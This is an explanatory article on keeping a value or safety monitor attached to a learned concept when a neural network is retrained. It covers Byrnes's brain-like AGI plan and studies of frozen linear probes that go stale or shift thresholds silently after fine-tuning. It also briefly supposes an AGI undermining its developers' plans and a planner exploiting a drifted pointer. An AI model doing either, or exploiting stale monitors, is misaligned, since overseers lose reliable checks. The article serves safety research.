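# Keeping a value attached to a learned concept when a neural network is retrained

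## What is a pointer from a value to a learned concept, and how can it come loose?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the network predicts or acts well. During training, the network forms internal representations, which are patterns of activity that correspond to things in its data, such as the sentiment of a film review or the location of a city. Nobody writes these patterns by hand, and they have no labels.

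Some AI safety researchers have proposed using such a representation as a goal. When designers try to write "support human well-being" directly into a reward function (the code that scores a system during training), a capable system can find ways to score well that nobody wanted. But a system that has learned from human language will already have some concept of well-being, so the designers could find the internal activity that encodes this concept and attach a high value to that activity. The stored link from the value to the activity is called a pointer, as is the link from a reward or a safety monitor to the activity it depends on. If the network keeps learning, the activity that encodes the concept may change while the stored link stays the same, leaving the value attached to something the designers never chose.

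### Byrnes's proposal

The fullest statement of the idea comes from Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes about a technology that does not exist yet, artificial general intelligence (AGI) built on the learning principles of the human brain. He classes it as model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward and also learns a world model, which represents and predicts its surroundings and is used for planning. In a brain, the world model is roughly the cortex, which Byrnes thinks learns its contents from scratch. A separate part, the value function, assigns each thought a valence, a number for how good or bad the thought seems. Plans are thoughts too, so valence determines which plans the system carries out.

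His illustration is a person who comes to love the moon. Imagine that the person you most admire tells you, at an impressionable moment, that the moon is the best thing there is, and that the remark takes hold completely. You would spend more time gazing at the moon, perhaps collect moon-themed trading cards, perhaps volunteer as an astronaut. You would strongly oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. Your knowledge of the moon has hardly changed. What has changed is the valence of one concept, and the change spreads because thoughts have parts. Byrnes offers a simple model in which the valence of a thought is a weighted average of the valences of its pieces:

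V(thought) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the valence of the i-th concept in the thought and aᵢ is its share of attention. Suppose "the moon" has valence 10, everything else has valence 0, and the moon takes up 40% of the thought "a moon poster on my wall". The poster then scores 4. (The villain's plan comes out negative, Byrnes suggests, because in that thought the moon is first present and then absent, and the value function responds to the change.)

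The proposal for AGI is to make the same change by hand. Once the system has learned what people mean by "human flourishing", engineers edit the value function to give the neural activity associated with those words an extremely high valence. They might also set the valence of everything else to zero. The system would then score plans by how strongly they activate that concept.

To make the edit, the engineers have to find the neural activity that represents the concept. Byrnes suggests letting the system watch videos and recording which neurons are active when somebody says "human flourishing". He concedes that this could just as well pick out "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", so he would also check when else these neurons are active and what they connect to. The need to find the activity also affects which concept he chooses. For "I am being corrigible and helpful" (corrigible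 meaning, roughly, willing to accept correction), the engineers would have to catch the system being sincerely helpful, and they cannot tell from its outward behaviour when it is. Flourishing is easier to find because videos can show it in other people's lives.

The edit must also come after the system understands the concept but before it is able and willing to undermine its developers' plans. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between those two moments. The edit would therefore come fairly early, with much of the system's learning still to come.

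Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he does not know whether it would lead to a good future. He was more pessimistic when he returned to it in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), where he compared a motivation system built this way to one on "a foundation of shifting sand".

### Directions, probes and thresholds

No brain-like AGI is available to experiment on, so the evidence about pointers comes from current networks, mostly language models. A language model processes its input in successive stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each token (a word or piece of a word). This list is called the activation vector, written h.

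Many concepts appear to correspond to a direction in the space of such vectors. A common recipe, which *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) applies, averages the activation vectors of examples of the concept, averages those of non-examples, and subtracts:

v = μ(positive) − μ(negative)

Consider a toy network whose activation vectors have only two numbers. The vectors for descriptions of flourishing lives average (3, 1), and those for descriptions of miserable lives average (1, 1). The concept direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), so only the first number distinguishes flourishing from misery.

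*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the widespread assumption that networks represent features as directions, and lists counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The survey also describes a network that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Simple classifiers did rather badly at reading "black piece" or "white piece" from its activity, but almost perfectly at reading "my piece" or "your piece". The network had encoded the information, but not in the terms the researchers first tried. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a concept direction has a definite meaning only for a given model, a given place inside it, a given definition of the feature and a given dataset. Further training changes the model, so a claim about the original may not apply to the retrained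 version.

The simplest pointer to a direction is a linear probe, a classifier that turns an activation vector into a score:

s = w·h + b

The vector w weights each number in h, and b is a constant. In the toy network, w = (1, 0) and b = −2 give flourishing lives a score of +1 and miserable ones −1. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses such probes in practice. The researchers run labelled prompts through the model, collect the activation vectors at one fixed layer near the middle, and train a probe to separate requests for help with cyberattacks from harmless ones. Their linear version averages w·h over all the tokens of the prompt. When the score exceeds a threshold, the system can step in instead of continuing its answer. Such probes add little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.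 The work informed monitors that Google has deployed in Gemini.

Two measures describe how well a probe works. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The operating point is the pair of rates the deployer gets in practice, which are the share of negatives and the share of positives that reach the threshold T. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, stress that AUC ignores the threshold. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, two harmful ones score 5 and 6, and T is 4. If a model update adds 2 to every score, each harmful prompt still outranks each harmless one and the AUC is still 1, but two of the three harmless prompts now reach the threshold. A deployer who set T to flag 1% of harmless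 prompts, and who checks only the AUC after an update, will not notice if that rate has changed.

Continual learning is training that goes on after deployment or in successive rounds and changes the same network. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for it, which are that the system meets new domains and that facts change while the task stays the same. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers do this centrally for deployed language models, in cycles of weeks to months. A brain-like AGI would learn all the time. In the *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes asks whether engineers would have to keep pausing such a system to reanalyse its "ever-shifting world-model and desires", and whether a firm that did so would lose out to a careless competitor.

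### Why the edit is exposed

Byrnes's 2025 essay describes two learning algorithms running side by side, one that updates a world model and one that updates desires. Learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes your world model but not your desires. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, you acquire a desire. Engineers could switch off or limit the algorithm that updates desires. Byrnes rules out switching off the other one, because an AGI has to keep learning how the world works to get anything important done.

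The frozen value is then attached to a part of the system that keeps changing. The edit points to a pattern of activity that matters to the designers only because of what it encoded at the time of the edit. Further training improves the world model's predictions, and good predictions do not require a concept to stay where it was. An extreme example would be to swap two neurons in the same layer, along with all the weights leading into and out of each. The network's outputs would stay the same, but a pointer to the first neuron would now land on the second. Ordinary training does not make such clean swaps, but it would not penalize one either, because the network would perform equally well.

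The value can go wrong in three ways. In coordinate drift, the network keeps the concept but encodes it in a different pattern of activity. Suppose that after more training the toy network gives flourishing lives an average of (1, 3), while miserable ones stay at (1, 1). The network still separates them as well as before, using the second number, but the old pointer, with w = (1, 0) and b = −2, scores both at −1. The pointer now gives the value meant for flourishing to whatever raises the first number, perhaps large crowds.

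Content drift leaves the pointer on the right concept but changes what falls under that concept. Suppose the residents of a town take a drug to stay contented, and the network at first places the town at (1, 1), with the miserable lives. After more training, it places the town at (3, 1). The first number still encodes flourishing and the pointer works as intended, but the system now values drugging the town.

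Finally, later reward can overwrite the value itself. An AGI that earns reward for every customer complaint it closes may come to value closed complaints more than flourishing, even if its concept of flourishing stays in the same place and keeps the same content. Byrnes would prevent this by patching the algorithm that updates desires so that the inserted desire can never fade and no other desire can grow comparably strong. The patch would not prevent either kind of drift in the world model.

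*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) draws a slightly different distinction, between motivation drift and representation drift. Motivation drift is a real change in preferences, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. Representation drift is a change in how an agent interprets the world, as when somebody decides that "pets" should include cows, so that cows now deserve the protection pets get. Motivation drift matches the overwriting of the value, and representation drift, judging by the paper's examples, is content drift. The paper has no category for coordinate drift because it discusses goals at the level of meaning, and coordinate drift arises only when someone stores a goal as an address inside a network.

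Herd and colleagues mainly argue that the cure for motivation drift makes representation drift worse. Humans let value spread by association, so helping the poor, which a Christian may first value as a religious duty, becomes valuable in its own right and often survives a loss of faith. A mind that values many things separately is less vulnerable to a change in any one concept. Hard-wiring a single goal stops preferences from drifting but removes that protection. Byrnes's patch, which inserts one desire that nothing may rival, comes close to the hard-wired case. He does allow useful habits and subgoals to acquire some valence of their own, but he wants it to stay well below that of flourishing, so they could not take its place if the concept of flourishing drifted. Herd and colleagues rely on an analogy with human psychology and report no experiment, so their argument gives a reason to expect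 a trade-off but no estimate of its size.

Both kinds of drift can happen without the system wanting them. Byrnes argues that an AGI would reject a plan to redefine flourishing as something easier to achieve, because it would judge the plan by its current values. But when drift comes from ordinary learning, there is no plan for the AGI to judge.

Pointer drift is most dangerous when it is silent, that is, when the pointer comes to track something else while every check in use still passes. Coordinate drift can easily go unnoticed this way. An engineer who inspects the value function finds the high valence stored where the team put it, and a colleague who asks the system about human flourishing gets thoughtful answers because the concept is intact. Neither check tests the link between the valence and the concept, which is the part that broke. Whether drift is silent therefore depends on the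 checks as much as on the network. A test that compared the pointer's scores on known examples before and after training would have caught the toy case at once.

### How far a monitor resembles a value

Most measurements of how further training affects pointers come from safety monitors. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reports that developers usually train a probe on a base model, freeze it, and keep using it as they compress or fine-tune the model (fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data). This assumes what Duan calls an "implicit contract" that the representation the probe depends on will stay stable. If the representation changes and the probe no longer picks out the concept well, the probe is stale. Byrnes's edit relies on the same assumption. A monitor and a value pointer both apply fixed coefficients to the activity of a network that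 has since changed, so a shift in coordinates that makes one stale should make the other stale too.

The resemblance is weaker for thresholds, because a monitor needs one to turn its score into a yes or no, while a value function mostly ranks plans. Adding the same amount to every plan's score doesn't change their ranking. So the uniform shift that ruins a monitor's false-alarm rate could be harmless to a value, at least until the system weighs flourishing against something else it values or compares a plan with doing nothing.

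In other respects, a value pointer is more vulnerable than a monitor. A monitor's score goes to a filter outside the network, which can block an answer but does not normally affect what the model learns. A value pointer's score selects the system's plans. Those plans determine what the system does and sees, and that experience trains the world model to which the pointer is attached. An error in the pointer can therefore lead to training that makes the error worse. Planning also searches for thoughts that score well, so it tends to find whatever the pointer wrongly rates highly. A monitor faces that kind of pressure mainly from attackers trying to get past it.

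A monitor is also easier to check than a value attached to human flourishing, because its maintainers can collect prompts that most reviewers would agree are harmful and run them through the old and new models. Reviewers would agree far less about examples of human flourishing, especially in the unfamiliar situations where a powerful system's choices would matter most. A brain-like AGI that learns as it runs also has no old and new versions to compare unless somebody stops it to save a copy.

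## How far do internal representations move under further training?

Swapping two neurons along with their weights changes a network's internal code without changing its outputs, and so do endless gradual changes. Suppose the last layer of a language model computes the vector (3, 1) for some text, and the model's weights for the word "garden" are (2, 0). The model scores "garden" as the next word by multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding, which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. Doubling the first number and halving the weight that multiplies it gives the vector (6, 1) and the weights (1, 0). The score is still 6, so the prediction is the same. But a pointer with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 scores the text at 1 before the change and 4 after it.

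When new data require a network to draw distinctions that its old task did not need, it can often reduce its errors by rearranging its existing representations, because each layer has a limited number of neurons. But further training starts from the old weights and changes them in small steps, so much of the old representation may survive.

### Networks with the same outputs

For one layer, there is a mathematical limit on how different two codes can be. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered networks that compute the probability of an output y, such as the next token, from an input x in this way:

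p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the activation vector just before the output, g(y) is a learned vector for each possible output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers have this form.

Take two such networks that give the same probability to every output for every input. For any two outputs a and b, the ratio of their probabilities must then be the same in both networks. The sums cancel in the ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

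(g₁(a) − g₁(b))·f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b))·f₂(x)

Each pair of outputs gives one linear equation. If the activation vectors contain M numbers, then M sufficiently different pairs give enough equations to solve for one vector in terms of the other:

f₂(x) = A f₁(x)

A is an invertible matrix (a linear change of coordinates that can be undone) and is the same for every input. The requirement that the pairs differ enough is called the diversity condition. It needs at least M + 1 possible outputs, which a language model has because its vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens.

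The theorem implies that if a linear probe can read a concept at this layer in one network, some linear probe can read it equally well in any network with the same outputs, so a corrected pointer exists. When flourishing moved from (3, 1) to (1, 3) in the toy network of the previous section, the matrix A swapped the two numbers, and the corrected pointer would have been w = (0, 1). But the theorem doesn't limit how much A can change the coordinates, so the old pointer can fail completely.

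The theorem also requires exactly equal outputs, whereas developers usually retrain a network to change its outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that similar outputs do not guarantee nearly linear relations between representations when similarity is measured in the usual way, by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average difference between two networks' log-probabilities, with each output weighted by its probability. The paper constructs pairs of networks whose output vectors g(y) sit in a different order around a circle. Lengthening these vectors made both networks more confident and reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the correlation between the two sets of activation vectors, after the best linear matching, never exceeded 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match. A confident network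 gives almost all its probability to one answer, so the arrangement of the other answers hardly affects the divergence, although it greatly affects the geometry.

Two networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but arranged the classes differently. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. The set-up was extreme because the last layer had only two numbers. The two networks' outputs were also not very similar, despite the similar losses. In a separate test on synthetic data, wider networks agreed more closely.

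The follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), reports a more worrying result for anyone who wants to keep a concept. "Teacher" networks learned to recognize 33 kinds of bird and attributes such as crest colour, and "student" networks then learned to match the teachers' output probabilities by minimizing KL divergence. The students named the birds slightly better than the teachers (93% against 91%). Yet freshly fitted linear probes could read the attribute from the students only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teachers and about 3% for guessing. When students instead matched the teachers' logits, which are the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, the probes were right 72% or 75% of the time, depending on the version of the loss.

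Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence limits the difference in logits if every output has a probability of at least τ. The squared difference is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 possible tokens, τ cannot be more than 1/50,000, which makes that factor at least 23 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

These results mostly describe what *can* happen between networks trained separately. A retrained network starts from the old network's weights, and the theory gives no reason to expect its representations to move as far as the bird students' did. The theory does show, however, that good outputs do not guarantee that a pointer is sound.

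There is even less assurance for the middle layers, where developers often attach probes. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) notes that linear concept representations often emerge there and may weaken or change form before the output. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more alike across models than the three earlier layers they tested.

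*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the theory to earlier layers in a weaker form. If two networks have the same outputs, their earlier representations match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²), where 1 + L bounds how much the rest of the network stretches or shrinks small distances. The error is zero at L = 0, but the square root is already 0.46 at L = 0.1 and reaches 1.7 at L = 1. The researchers concede that L is difficult to measure in a real network. Even with zero error, the representations can still differ by a rotation, which is enough to make a pointer stale.

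### What a routine update does to a frozen probe

Duan provides the broadest measurements of how well pointers survive. He trained linear probes on two language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze them, and applied them to updated versions of the same models. There were four monitors:

- harmfulness, for harmful requests;
- privacy, for text containing personal details;
- refusal, for requests that a model ought to refuse, as opposed to safe requests that merely look alarming;
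- high stakes, for artificial prompts that pair serious and trivial versions of the same topics.

Each probe took as input the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers. Duan trained five copies of each probe on different subsamples of the data. With 12 kinds of update, the full design had 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. He completed 2,520 of them; the rest required compressed versions of Gemma that nobody had published.

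Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes less memory and compute to run. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. Duan trained one such correction for general instruction-following, one for safety and one for removing personal information, and tested each as a separate add-on and again after merging it permanently into the weights. The last update was QLoRA, which trains the correction on top of a quantized network.

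| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantization (8-bit or 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

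Quantization did almost no harm, with 1.9% of cells losing 0.05 or more across all its forms. Fine-tuning did that much damage in nearly half of its cells, and in about one in seven it left a probe that Duan counts as unusable. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to reproduce the original network's behaviour, which tends to keep the activations in place too, while fine-tuning is not designed to do this. Almost exactly the same cells failed whether or not the correction was merged, so the cause must be the change in the weights and not the way the model is served.

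The damage also depended heavily on the concept. Across all the updates, the share of cells with a large drop was 57% for privacy, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These percentages understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of each monitor's cells came from quantization, which caused only 16 large drops in the whole grid. The privacy monitor had 360 large drops in total, so at least 344 of its 420 fine-tuned cells (82%) had one. For the refusal monitor, the share of fine-tuned cells with a large drop was at most 12%.

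The reason the privacy probe did so badly is less certain. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to handle personal information differently, so they probably changed the activity that the probe read. But safety training did little harm to the refusal probe, so retraining a behaviour does not always displace the matching concept. Duan also suggests that narrow features close to the surface of the text, such as the presence of a phone number, are easier to displace than broad ones such as harmfulness. If he is right, that is mildly encouraging for a concept as broad as human flourishing, though four monitors are too few to establish the pattern.

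The damage was mainly coordinate drift, meaning that in most cases the concept had moved without disappearing. In a check on 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. He also built a predictor that used only information available before the update. For a monitor excluded from its training data, it ranked the performance drops with a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for a simple table of averages. The predictor could help a team decide which pointers to check first, but it is far too rough to replace checking.

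### A direction can turn while the probe still works

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested larger changes to the model and got a much more encouraging result. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each: the developer's instruction-tuned chat model and a "distilled" reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model.

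The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt excluded from its training. He also measured how far the safety direction had turned in each successor. This direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

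| Base model | Turn in distilled model | Change in AUC | Turn in instruction-tuned model | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC barely changed, and the size of the turn did not predict how much the AUC changed. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The estimates are imprecise. For the distilled mathematics model, the interval on XSTest runs from −0.045 to +0.039, so a loss close to Duan's threshold of 0.05 is possible.

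After a turn of 30 degrees, a probe should keep 87% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts that is available in the new model. This estimate treats the activation vectors of the two groups of prompts as round clouds of the same size. A probe measures position along one line. If the line between the centres of the clouds turns away from the probe's line by an angle θ, the distance between the centres along the probe's line shrinks to cos θ of its true length, or 87% when θ is 30°, while the width of each cloud along that line stays the same.

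Even that loss is small when measured by AUC. If a new probe would reach an AUC of 0.92 on the updated model, the centres of the clouds are about 1.99 standard deviations apart. Multiplying by 0.87 gives about 1.72, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.89. A fairly large turn would therefore look minor in AUC, even if the probe lost everything the formula allows.

The old probes lost less than the formula predicts. For the turns in the distilled models, the formula gives 82% to 86%, but the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved. Tsatsos suggests that part of each turn went into directions that don't affect the probe's output. The toy network shows how this could happen. Flourishing and miserable lives originally differ by (2, 0). Suppose that after more training they differ by (2, 1.15), which is a turn of 30 degrees. The gap along the old pointer, w = (1, 0),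 is still 2, because the added difference is entirely in the second number.

A new probe could also use that second number, but it would gain little if lives of both kinds already varied widely along it. If the spread within each group is 1 in the first number and 2 in the second, the best new probe gets a separation of 2.08 and the old one still has 2, which is 96%. The cosine formula does not apply to this example because the clouds are not round. The evidence that real models behave this way is weak. It comes from four distilled models, and the instruction-tuned ones fell both above and below what the formula predicts.

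Distillation turned the safety direction by an amount comparable to 38 other directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every model family. This suggests that distillation rearranges activations generally. If so, a concept's direction would move even if the new training had nothing to do with that concept.

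In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning alone hardly moved the representations. He examined models that other researchers had trained this way from the same base models. Their activation vectors had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left these models out of the main study because a network that has barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe still works after change. For the same reason, they provide little evidence that Byrnes's proposal would work, even though it involves reinforcement learning. The AGI's world model would also keep learning, which could move concepts regardless of the rewards.

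### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the gap is probably due to the concept being monitored. Duan built his refusal monitor from XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used, and it held up best of his four monitors. Both studies found that probes trained on these prompts usually survive. Tsatsos did not test a privacy probe, which was Duan's worst case, so his results cannot show whether one would have survived distillation.

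The updates also differed. The probes held up better under distillation on 800,000 samples than under a small LoRA correction, even though distillation is a much heavier intervention. The amount of training therefore appears to be a poor guide to the damage. Duan's corrections were narrower, and two of them targeted behaviour closely related to what his monitors measured.

The two studies also probed different positions in the text. Duan probed only the last token of a prompt in chat format, where a model is about to begin its reply. Tsatsos used plain text and averaged over the last eight tokens, which may smooth out changes that affect only one position. Neither study compared the two methods directly. But position seems to matter, since Duan found that probes reading the model's response lost more AUC than those reading the prompt (0.082 against 0.030, in a check on 12 cells).

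Tsatsos also picked the layer that worked best on his training prompts, while Duan used the same six layers throughout. That choice cannot explain the whole difference between their results, because a simpler probe that Tsatsos tested at every layer of every successor lost at most 0.030.

In other networks, how far a representation moves depends strongly on depth. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an image model to tell individual gorillas apart and compared how it encoded an animal's sex before and after. Probes trained separately on each version predicted sex about equally well. But the cosine between the old and new probe directions fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last, where the direction had turned by roughly 75 degrees. The old probes still worked on the fine-tuned model through most of the network,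 but did worse near the output, where the representation serves the new task most directly.

The 75 degrees may overstate the movement, because two probes can have different weights even when the concept has not moved. Tsatsos got lower cosines from probe weights (0.67 to 0.77) than from differences between averages (0.82 to 0.86) on the same distilled models. Still, the gorilla result is a reason to prefer a middle layer for a pointer if the concept is readable there. It also limits the use of the theorem on equal outputs, whose strongest form covers only the last layer.

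### Comparing whole sets of features

A probe tests one concept at a time, while a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features from a network's activity and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. If a dictionary learned from one version of a model also works on the next, many features must have stayed roughly where they were.

Tsatsos reviews several tests of this kind. Kissane and colleagues (2024) used a dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B to rebuild the activity of the chat version. The rebuilt activity preserved 98.85% of the model's performance at predicting the next word, barely less than the 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The same approach worked poorly on the first Gemma 2B model. Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared base and chat versions of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 and found that the base dictionaries rebuilt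 the chat models' activity 7% to 8% less accurately.

A dictionary could do well on these totals, recovering 99% of a model's performance, and still miss the one feature to which a value is attached. Galichin and colleagues also report that features from the base model remain relevant in the chat model but activate in different patterns, which they call feature drift. For a value pointer, this could be content drift, since the feature might stay in the same place but respond to different things.

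Minder and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models and so can separate the features they share from those only one has. An engineer could use this method to check whether a feature for flourishing exists in both versions of a network before relying on a pointer to it. Like the probe studies, these comparisons generally show that fine-tuning keeps most of a network's features, with exceptions that vary by model and concept.

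### One update and many

All of these measurements compare a model with a single successor. A system that learns continually would go through many such changes, and the losses could add up. Suppose each round of training turned a concept direction by 30 degrees, each time towards a new and unrelated part of the activation space. The cosines would multiply, so the cosine with the original direction would be about 0.49 after five rounds and 0.24 after ten. A pointer that still matched the concept well after the first update would match it poorly by the tenth. The actual loss could be smaller, since later turns might partly undo earlier ones or be in directions that the pointer is not sensitive to.

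AUC is also a lenient test for a goal, because it measures only how well a probe sorts ordinary examples. A planner searching for high-scoring thoughts could go well outside the range of those examples, where a small turn can matter more. If the concept direction in the toy network turns by 30 degrees while the old pointer keeps its weights, the pointer gives half a point (sin 30° = 0.5) for every unit of movement along a direction that now has nothing to do with flourishing. Ordinary examples may vary by only a unit or two in that direction, but a plan that moved 100 units along it would gain 50 points, far more than the 2 points that separate a flourishing life from a miserable one.

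## How can a pointer fail without any test showing it?

A test of a pointer reduces thousands of scores to one or two numbers, and some kinds of damage don't change those numbers. Suppose a pointer's scores for non-examples of a concept follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for examples follow N(4, 1). The AUC is 0.998, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the non-examples and 95% of the examples.

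Suppose further training adds 1 to every score. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.998, but 9% of the non-examples now reach the threshold. If training instead subtracts 1 from every score, the AUC is still the same, but detection (the share of examples that reach the threshold) falls from 95% to 75%.

The upward shift causes false alarms in a monitor, and the downward shift causes missed attacks. Neither shift matters for a valued concept while the system only ranks plans against one another. But suppose the value function subtracts a fixed 2.33 for the effort of carrying out a plan, so the system acts only on plans with a flourishing score above that. It would then carry out 9% of the plans that help nobody after the upward shift, and after the downward shift it would pass over 25% of the plans that do help, instead of 5%.

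### Thresholds in real updates

Shire and Kim looked for such shifts in 16 updates of public language models. For each update, they trained a linear probe on the old model to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new model. They repeated the test on two of the updates with a second collection of prompts, for a total of 18 cases. The seven updates in the earlier batch were mostly moves from a base model to the developer's chat version. The nine in the later batch were new releases of chat models and single stages in their training.

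They counted an update as damaging if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less. It at least doubled in eight of the nine cases from the earlier batch and in two of the nine from the later one, which also contained a single case where it fell below half. The two batches differ in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the kind of update may not be the reason for the gap. These are five of the 18 cases:

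| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last stage of chat training | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

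In the worst case, the first Mistral update, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is slightly higher than the ratio of these two rates because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts.) The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases.

Detection rose in all ten cases where the false-positive rate doubled, so those probes had become oversensitive. The second Mistral update instead halved detection. An operator who watched only the number of alarms would have seen fewer and might have taken that for an improvement. With only one such case, we can't tell how often this happens.

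With a threshold set to flag 5% of benign prompts, the rate doubled in five cases instead of ten. If scores follow a bell curve, we should expect smaller multiples at a looser threshold. In the opening example, adding 1 to every score multiplies the false-positive rate by about 5 if the threshold originally flagged 5% of non-examples, by 9 if it flagged 1%, and by more than 40 if it flagged about one in 30,000. A system that acted only on exceptionally promising plans would have its threshold far out in the tail, where a small shift multiplies the false-positive rate the most.

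A uniform shift is also easier to repair than a weakened signal. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) tested both kinds of damage on artificial scores. Shifting the scores left the AUC unchanged but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered the AUC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the lost accuracy. To tell the two apart, Varshney recommends fitting a line that predicts the new scores from the old ones. A pure shift moves the line up or down but leaves its slope at 1, while a weakened signal flattens it.

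### Estimating the false-positive rate without new labels

Shire and Kim also asked which checks would have detected the damage. They reused the earlier batch, this time with a probe at every second layer, which gave 156 combinations of update, prompt collection and layer. Duan's criteria for a stale probe (an AUC that falls by 0.05 or more, or ends below 0.70) flagged two, or 1.9% of the damaged combinations.

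Their alternative starts from a simple description of what an update does to the scores of benign prompts. If those scores have average μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, then

new score ≈ μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The update shifts the scores and stretches or compresses their spread. Shire and Kim call this the two-moment model, after the two statistics it uses, the average and the standard deviation. The change in spread matters as much as the shift in the average. If the average in the opening example stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows to 1.5, the threshold of 2.33 is only 1.55 standard deviations away, and 6% of non-examples reach it instead of 1%.

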